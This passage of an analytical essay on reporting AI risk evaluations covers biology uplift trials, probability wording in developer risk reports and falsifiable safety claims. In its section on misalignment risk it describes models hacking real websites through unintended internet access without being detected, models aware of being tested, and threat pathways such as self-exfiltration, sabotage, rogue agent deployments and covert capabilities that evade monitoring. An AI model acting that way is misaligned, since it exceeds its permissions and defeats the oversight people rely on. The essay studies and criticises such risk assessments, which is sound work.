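| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| A 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| One standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last reading is unlikely, since individual scores would have to be spread almost as widely as the scale allows. On either of the other two readings, people with Opus 4 did better than the control group, and the interval includes 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to rule out the higher level. The conclusion about Sonnet 4 is less certain. Its ratio is clearly below 2.8 if "±" is a standard deviation, but not if it is a 95% interval. The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. But Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including an expert review.

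Several other CONSORT items are missing. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" but does not mention assigning people at random, hiding the groups from the graders or registering a trial plan. It also does not explain the sample size or say whether anyone dropped out. The results support only the conclusion that people with Opus 4 wrote higher-scoring plans than people without it. Every plan still contained a critical failure, and nobody tried to carry out any of the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

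### A registered trial in a real laboratory

OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts, but those questions involved no lab work, so it was unclear whether AI models would also help people in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

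The primary outcome, registered before the participants began, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher by Newcombe's method.

These two intervals lead to different conclusions, which is a good reason to report both. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion to rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with AI, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The trial rules out gains of 22 or 15 percentage points. But both rises are also slightly more than a doubling, and the trial does not rule out a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence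 there was not a large effect". This holds for the number of extra people who would succeed out of every hundred, but not for the ratio of the success rates, which matters if a few successes could be catastrophic.

The problem is clear from the sample-size item. Hong and colleagues chose about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot work suggested. With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

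Participant flow also mattered, because one result depended on who was counted. Twenty-five people stopped early or missed too many sessions, and the team included them in the main analysis. With everyone included, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, a secondary task, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). A team free to choose its outcome and participants after the trial could have announced that AI helps novices in the lab. That may be true, but growing cells was one of four secondary outcomes, and the team did not adjust for testing several.

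After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They label this analysis post hoc. They also disclose that they changed the statistical test and lowered one task's pass mark after the trial began but before they learned who was in which group. Readers can judge these changes because they were disclosed, and neither looks self-serving.

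Even a careful report can contain a misleading measure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them finished it, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and lab notebooks showed that only 29 had used, in their last attempt, a combination that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 in 29), not 21% (12 in 56). The models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models that the team tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

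### How the comparator and the outcome change the answer

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result from laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. It describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which lists uplift studies since 2023, repeats the mistake by reporting a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy.

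The choice of comparator can change what a trial measures. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. One group used Reflection's model Beam and the other used Kimi K3, a competing model. This comparison is suitable for testing whether releasing Beam adds much to the help people can already get, but it can't show how much Beam helps compared with having no AI. A series of such trials could also miss a gradual rise in how much models help, as can comparisons between successive models.

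| Study | People | Comparator | Main outcome | Effect (95% interval) | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet | Score for a written plan | Ratio 2.53 (not given) | Better plans on paper |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet | Completing three lab tasks | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | No gain above about 7 points with mid-2025 models; a doubling remains possible |
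| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Internet | Accuracy on computer tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Large gain on questions and coding |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Small sample | Kimi K3 | Score for a written plan | Fewer non-zero scores and a lower maximum with Beam | No sign in this sample that Beam helps more than Kimi K3 |

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should copy clinical trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work instead of statistical power. One of its reasons is that nobody currently uses these studies to make yes-or-no decisions. But Anthropic had used a trial for such a decision that same year, to help determine which protections Opus 4 needed.

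The argument is more persuasive for very small studies. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did well, including those without AI, so there was little room for improvement. The most useful finding was the description of what happened, which suggested that basic lab work is easier for novices than many experts had assumed.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

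Unlike a drug, an AI model can be replaced by a newer version while researchers are testing it. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, and the team gave them to participants as they were released. The paper came out six months after the last session, by which time Anthropic had moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises CONSORT-AI's assumption that the treatment stays fixed, and recommends keeping to one model version throughout a trial. That makes the result easier to interpret, though it may be out of date sooner. A finding of uplift probably stays valid longer than a finding of no uplift, because a later model is unlikely to be less capable. A developer that cites an old null result for a new model needs separate evidence that the result still holds.

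Drug trials are designed mainly to avoid approving a treatment that doesn't work, so researchers demand strong evidence before claiming an effect. In a test of whether an AI model gives dangerous help, the worse mistake is to miss a real effect. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, a tenth of the usual 5%. Under that rule, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 600 people per group instead of 350, and a developer that kept its trial small would be even more likely to find "no significant uplift". For safety decisions, the upper end of the confidence interval is a better guide than the significance test.

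Anthropic designed, ran and reported the Claude 4 trial and used it to decide on its own model's protections. Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest, and 23 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample had industry money or donated medicines. But those trials had public register entries that their sponsors could not change unnoticed. The laboratory trial was more independent than Anthropic's, although its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

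A journal can reject a trial report and a drug regulator can refuse to approve a treatment, while a developer can publish a system card on its own website without anyone's approval. But COMPare showed that journal editors mostly didn't use their power to insist on correct reporting. Developers could adopt registration more easily because it doesn't require a gatekeeper. Hong and colleagues registered their trial on a public website, AsPredicted.org, and later added a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. A developer could do the same for its next uplift study and link to the entry in the system card.

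## Overall risk levels stated in words or as probabilities

No test can measure an overall risk level as a frequency, the way a trial can measure a success rate and give an interval for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". That phrase expresses a belief about how likely the model is to contribute to a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so readers need to know what probability Anthropic had in mind and whether other readers will understand the phrase the same way.

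### How readers interpret probability words

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of their office, what the phrase meant. Kent put the probability of an attack at about 65%, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

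Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, and proposed fixed meanings for a few terms. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6. He called colleagues who resisted this "poets" and those who wanted numbers "mathematicians". People who write about AI risk today are divided in much the same way.

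Later experiments tested whether publishing fixed meanings solves the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a numerical range to each of its probability terms. In 2009, the psychologists Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people what probability each of 13 sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when people had its table of meanings. They also varied with people's existing views on climate change. Putting the numerical range beside the word reduced the disagreement. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, Budescu and colleagues again found that answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

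Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using the probability terms of US intelligence agencies. People's interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time without any guide, and 66% of the time when the numerical range appeared in brackets after the word. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not substantially improve the match. A developer that defines "unlikely" on page 22 therefore can't expect readers to remember the definition on page 71.

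If readers of safety reports behave in the same way, many will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the developer intended. Weber and Hilton showed in 1990 that people also interpret such words differently depending on how severe an event is and how common they think it is. For example, most people who call a 5% chance of a flight delay low would not use the same word for a 5% chance of a crash.

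### Two official scales

The IPCC's guidance and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for intelligence analysis, both assign probability ranges to words, but the ranges differ.

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally unlikely" (IPCC) or "almost no chance" (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |
| "Very unlikely" | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| "About as likely as not" (IPCC) or "roughly even chance" (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
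| "Likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| "Very likely" | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| "Virtually certain" (IPCC) or "almost certain" (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |

Climate scientists would call a 15% chance "unlikely", while intelligence analysts would call it "very unlikely". If a developer uses either term without naming a scale, readers can't tell what range of probabilities it means.

Neither the IPCC scale nor the ICD 203 scale suits rare catastrophes. The lowest IPCC term covers everything below 1%, so it applies equally to a chance of one in 200 and a chance of one in a million. ICD 203 has no term for chances below 1%. To describe such risks in words, a developer would need to define several more levels, perhaps one for each factor of ten.

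The IPCC and ICD 203 standards both separate *likelihood*, how probable an event is, from *confidence*, how well founded that judgement is. For example, two people might both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, one with very high confidence after testing it thousands of times and the other with very low confidence because they have never seen it. IPCC authors choose one of five confidence levels based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. ICD 203 forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

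### How Anthropic's levels have changed

Anthropic has published overall levels for the risk from misaligned models since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed two models already in use. The name and exact scope of the risk have changed slightly since then.

| Date | Models | Level |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
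| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "low", later corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2 | "low" |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but still described it as "very low". Because that term has no stated upper limit, readers can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

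The June correction shows how easily the levels get mixed up. The system card's executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In August the company deliberately raised the level to "low", but anyone who had read only the original summary would have seen no change. METR was similarly inconsistent in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreeing in the executive summary that the risk was "low" and later that it was "very low". Percentages that differed by a factor of ten would have been harder to confuse.

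### What the August report defines

Anthropic uses at least five grades of probability in the headings of its August 2026 argument about misalignment: "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely". The argument also has a section defining kinds of misalignment, which Mowshowitz goes through term by term in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For example, misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, "context-dependent" if it needs narrower conditions that testing could miss, and "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. None of the definitions Mowshowitz discusses gives a numerical range for "unlikely" or "somewhat likely".

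The argument has a mathematical form even though its inputs are words. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its protections fail to prevent. It considers eight pathways to such harm, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself out of the company's control. For these pathways, it divides the risk into three parts and treats each part as a product:

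risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's main claims |
|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) and likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3); harm somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) and likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |

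Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several of the others because a model with such capabilities could undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in training, is low.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but hard to use because nobody knows how to measure the terms. Readers can still use it to see which claim to dispute. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic rates one part of the total as "low" in Claim 8. The formula adds up risks, so the total can't be lower than any one of them, and the overall level can't be "very low". Yet Anthropic concludes from its claims that the risk from the eight pathways is very low, then raises the level to "low" because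 of increased uncertainty.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In August, Anthropic had specific reasons to be less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its admission that its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in models' capabilities. Mowshowitz points to a monitoring failure. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

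Three incidents in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 47,000. But nobody noticed them at the time, which is more serious because much of the argument for low risk depends on Anthropic detecting bad behaviour when it happens.

Raising the level was reasonable. Suppose a company is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%. That is about 11 times the company's central estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the company's reasoning is wrong.

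Readers can't tell from a single word whether confidence in the central estimate has fallen or the estimate itself has changed. Anthropic could have used the IPCC's approach and written "the risk is very low, with medium confidence, where we previously had high confidence". Readers would then have known that new evidence had weakened the argument for low risk without directly showing the models to be more dangerous.

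### How unlikely steps combine

Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and a developer describes each as "unlikely". The next table shows the chance that all three happen if they are independent.

| Meaning of "unlikely" | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| 10% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% (the bottom of the ICD 203 range) | 0.8%, or 1 in 125 |
| 33% (the top of the IPCC range) | 3.6%, or 1 in 28 |
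| 45% (the top of the ICD 203 range) | 9.1%, or 1 in 11 |

If a developer's argument multiplies three probabilities, all described by the same word, two readers whose interpretations of that word differ by a factor of nine will reach overall risk estimates that differ by a factor of 729. Both could accept every sentence of the argument and still disagree about whether the risk is tiny or alarming.

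The steps may not be independent, either. Suppose each has a 10% chance, so that independence would give 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, and that each step then has an 80% chance of going wrong. For the overall chance of each step to stay at 10%, it must be about 6.3% when the model lacks those capabilities. The chance of all three is then:

0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 2.6%

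This is 26 times the figure for independent steps, although "10%" is still correct for each step on its own. The August argument may have the same weakness. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz also disputes Claim 6, because pervasive misalignment that had escaped detection would probably escape mitigation too.

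Dependence matters in a different way for Claim 3, where Anthropic combines four lines of evidence on whether the models have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and again based on the alignment assessment. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately bad training, and again based on the actual training process. From all four together, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

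Four subclaims that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and a single subclaim of "unlikely" would move them to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, while "somewhat unlikely" would move them to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the odds for all four gives ¼ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ¼, or 1 to 36, which is a probability of 2.7%. But if all four subclaims depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed bad behaviour, they partly overlap. If they overlap completely, the probability stays at about 20%. A reader who accepted all four could therefore reasonably reject "very unlikely".

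Small risks also add up across pathways. If each of eight independent pathways has a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 3.9%. A developer that describes the risk from each pathway only as "low" can't show that the total risk is low too.

### What reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these arguments, and it separates whether a conclusion is right from whether the developer's evidence supports it. In its 2025 review, METR rated the information and reasoning behind each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim. It asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

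In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it considered several subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments. It was also concerned that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment, which had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR was more confident in the overall conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

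Those four weeks provide little direct evidence about catastrophes, because a model with a 10% yearly chance of causing one would cause none in that time about 99% of the time. The weeks provide more evidence about lesser incidents and surprising new abilities, which would probably appear sooner and more often.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR found that the survey had too few participants and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence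 of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The review gave readers better grounds for believing that the risk was "very low", although the stated risk level did not change.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review that used only the internal version of the August report. Such a review can test whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the underlying data are correct.

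The dispute over automated research in the same report was about the size of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

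Both descriptions fit an estimate of 1.97. But one of Anthropic's policy thresholds applies at a factor of two, so readers of the public version could easily conclude that the company was safely below it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

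METR's own estimate was more specific than the public statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports it as roughly a doubling in the pace of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. METR did not use a formula to produce that range, and it explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The range is still useful because it makes clear that the evidence did not settle whether the true figure was above or below two.

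### The argument over numbers

METR used words to describe the risk at four developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

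This conclusion is fairly precise about what the agents could do but much less so about how likely they were to do it. Critics asked for probabilities, arguing that a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk lead to different decisions. The word "plausibly" could describe either. If a rogue deployment would cause $100 billion of damage (an invented figure), the expected loss is $10 million at 0.01% and $1 billion at 1%, so a security measure costing $100 million could be worth its cost only in the second case.

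People who prefer words reply that any such number would be falsely precise. Climate scientists can base many of their probabilities on physical models and long records of observations, but nobody has a tested model of how often AI agents go rogue. A figure such as 0.3% would look like a measurement, and others would quote it without the caveats.

The best evidence against this reply comes from geopolitical forecasting, another field without reliable models. Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts to the ranges of common probability terms, including those in ICD 203, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Using words instead of numbers would therefore have discarded real information. But these forecasters could learn from their mistakes because the answers were known fairly soon, and nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting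 AI catastrophes.

Forecasts of extreme risks show much less agreement, and can depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Months of debate did little to close the gap. The institute also found that members of the public gave far lower answers when asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples, than when asked for a percentage.

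This is a good argument against publishing one number, but it doesn't justify publishing one word instead, because a word hides an eightfold disagreement just as completely as an average does. *Expert elicitation* is an alternative in which organisers define an event precisely, ask several experts separately for a probability and a plausible range, let them compare reasons and revise their answers, and publish the spread.

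Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a model will cause a $100 billion catastrophe within a year, and answer 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. The median is 0.1%. The ordinary average is 0.52%, and the geometric average, which gives less weight to high answers, is 0.06%. Publishing just one of these figures would create the false precision that people who prefer to state risk in words complain about.

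Yet the five answers are enough for some decisions. They are not enough for others.

| Cost of a measure that would prevent the catastrophe | Worth buying if the risk exceeds | Experts above that level |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.005% | 4 of 5 |
| $200 million | 0.2% | 2 of 5 |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1 of 5 |

The cheapest measure is easy to justify even though the experts disagree. Whether to buy the second depends on how much weight to give the most worried experts, because it is worth buying at the average risk estimate but not at the median. All five experts might have signed a statement that the risk was "very low", but that statement would not have helped with any of these decisions.

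Experts in elicitation exercises tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and a company's own staff may share the same blind spots. Organisers can test for overconfidence by including questions that will soon have answers, such as how many incidents of a certain kind monitoring will detect in the next three months. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, that expert's other ranges are probably too narrow as well. Good results would still be weak evidence that an expert can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

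The IPCC's guidance allows less precise claims where even a rough probability would be a guess. An IPCC report may give only the direction of a change if the evidence supports nothing more, an order of magnitude if one can be justified, and ranges and probabilities as the evidence improves. A developer following the same approach could write: "Five experts put the yearly risk between 0.001% and 2%, with a median of 0.1%. We have low confidence in these figures, because most of the experts assumed that our monitoring would catch an attempt."

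## Stating in advance what evidence would overturn a safety claim

A developer can explain away almost any later result unless it has already stated what would change its mind, whether it describes the risk in words or as a probability. The claim that reviewers would find fewer than 50 deceptive conversations in 10,000 was fairly easy to make falsifiable because it depended on one count. A verdict that a model is safe enough to release is harder to make falsifiable because it depends on many tests, which can disagree with one another and which the developer may have run badly.

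### The parts of a falsifiable verdict

A developer needs to settle six things before it sees the results.

| Part | What the developer specifies | What it could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The event or measurement that counts, and who judges it | Redefine "meaningful help" after the test |
| Population of tasks | The tasks, users and conditions that the verdict covers | Dismiss a bad result as unrepresentative |
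| Elicitation standard | The tools, prompts, number of attempts and active safeguards | Mistake a half-hearted test for a weak model |
| Threshold | The result at which the verdict changes | Call any score reassuring |
| Decision rule | What happens when results conflict | Rely on whichever test favours release |
| Scope | The model version, and the date when the verdict expires | Cite old evidence for a new model |

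When every test has its own threshold, it is easy to overlook the rule for combining the results. Mowshowitz describes two measures of Anthropic's internal Model 2 that give different impressions. On the company's index of overall capability, the model was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the company had set thresholds of three points on the index and 60% on the test, Model 2 would have crossed only the second. That would have overturned a safety claim if crossing either threshold was enough, but not if the rule required both.

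In the STREAM checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results on each test would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They also ask developers to give "falsification" conditions for their overall conclusion and to say whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A test result rules a danger in if a harmless model would almost never produce it, and rules the danger out if a dangerous model would almost never produce it. Few tests can produce both kinds of result. The next table gives two invented tests for a developer that initially thinks there is a 20% chance its model has a dangerous capability.

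| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions about laboratory methods | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Completing a realistic project unaided | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

A model that fails the basic questions is probably harmless, but passing them is weak evidence of danger because most harmless models pass too. Passing the realistic project is alarming, but failing it is only mildly reassuring because 70% of dangerous models would also fail. If a developer runs only the project and reports that its model "could not complete the task", its evidence of safety is much weaker than it may appear.

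For biology and chemistry benchmarks, Reed and colleagues suggest human expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. A model that scores well below experts on troubleshooting questions probably can't replace their advice. A model that scores above them is not necessarily dangerous, since making a weapon also takes materials, manual skill and persistence. A score above the experts' therefore means that the risk is no longer ruled out, but the developer needs further tests to rule it in.

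Developers also need a default for inconclusive results. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could keep a model on its lower level of protection if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If they had passed a threshold, it had to put stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic therefore had to rule danger out to keep the lower level, which is why it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous. This default was cautious, but the policy let the company judge how far was "sufficiently far away".

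### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts in 2025

In spring 2025, developers often reported high scores and then concluded that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that the fourth was reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to separate strong models. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not explain what evidence would have shown that they already could. In cybersecurity, it judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them.

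Anthropic's cyber results had a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already completed two of three simulated network attacks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on all three, but it didn't report how many Opus 4 completed, and it ruled out dangerous capabilities. For biology, Anthropic published thresholds for many individual tests but mostly didn't explain what crossing them would mean or which ones its conclusion depended on. One threshold, in a trial of how much the model helped people plan a biological attack, was so high that even a perfect score would have fallen short of it.

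Critics objected at the time that the companies had not explained why such results indicated safety, or what results would have changed the companies' minds. This objection did not depend on showing that the models were dangerous. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were low enough to make its reassuring conclusion plausible, but readers could not tell how high the scores would have had to be to change that conclusion.

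Some current reports do better. Anthropic had marked 0.80 as a notable score on its long virology tasks, and it applied the matching protections when Mythos 5.1 exceeded that score. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also lists ways its argument about misalignment could be wrong, for example if models' covert capabilities are stronger than it believes or if dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow. Anthropic could make these limitations testable by stating what observations would lead it to abandon its claims. For example, it could say that it would abandon the claim about covert capabilities if a model completed a hidden side task unnoticed in more than 5% of runs.

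The older problem persists in the hardest cases. Mowshowitz asked what feasibility grade above 3 out of 10 would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold for new biological weapons, the same question critics had asked about o3. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored stated what evidence would overturn its claims, and nobody appears to have checked systematically whether the 2026 reports do so more often.

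### How weak elicitation produces false reassurance

A low score can rule out a danger only if the developer tried hard to get a high one. Companies sometimes test a model without tools that a real user would have, or let it fail because it stopped early or put its answer in the wrong format. A motivated user would fix these problems.

Several published results changed dramatically when somebody tested more thoroughly:

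- On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100% through better elicitation.
- On part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

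In the RE-Bench case, the difference between Anthropic's and METR's results was ten times the difference between the two models. Someone who read only Anthropic's figures could have concluded that even the newer model was far from a score the older one had already passed.

The Meta case also shows that a safety verdict can be correct even when the argument for it is wrong. According to critics, the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities even with better elicitation. But the original tests could not have shown this, because a score of 5% in one set-up does not show that a model lacks a skill if it scores 100% in another.

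The number of attempts matters whenever a user can recognise success. A model with a 15% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. The 73% figure is the relevant one for someone looking for a working exploit, because they can test each attempt by running it. It would be less relevant for a novice mixing chemicals, who may not be able to tell which of eight sets of instructions is right.

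Weak elicitation can make a rule-out test nearly useless. Suppose that, in the earlier example, it raises the share of dangerous models that fail the basic questions from 5% to 40%, and the share of harmless models that fail from 40% to 60%. A fail would then lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 14%, instead of to 3%. A pass would still be meaningful, since poor prompting can hardly give a model an ability it lacks.

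Developers can decide in advance how much effort to put into raising a model's test score before they rely on it. For example, a developer could agree to keep improving the prompts and tools until three more days of work raise the score by less than two points, and to give outsiders the same budget to beat it. If the outsiders beat it by more than five points, the developer would treat its original score as a lower limit and the safety claim as unresolved.

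### Thresholds that are published but not binding

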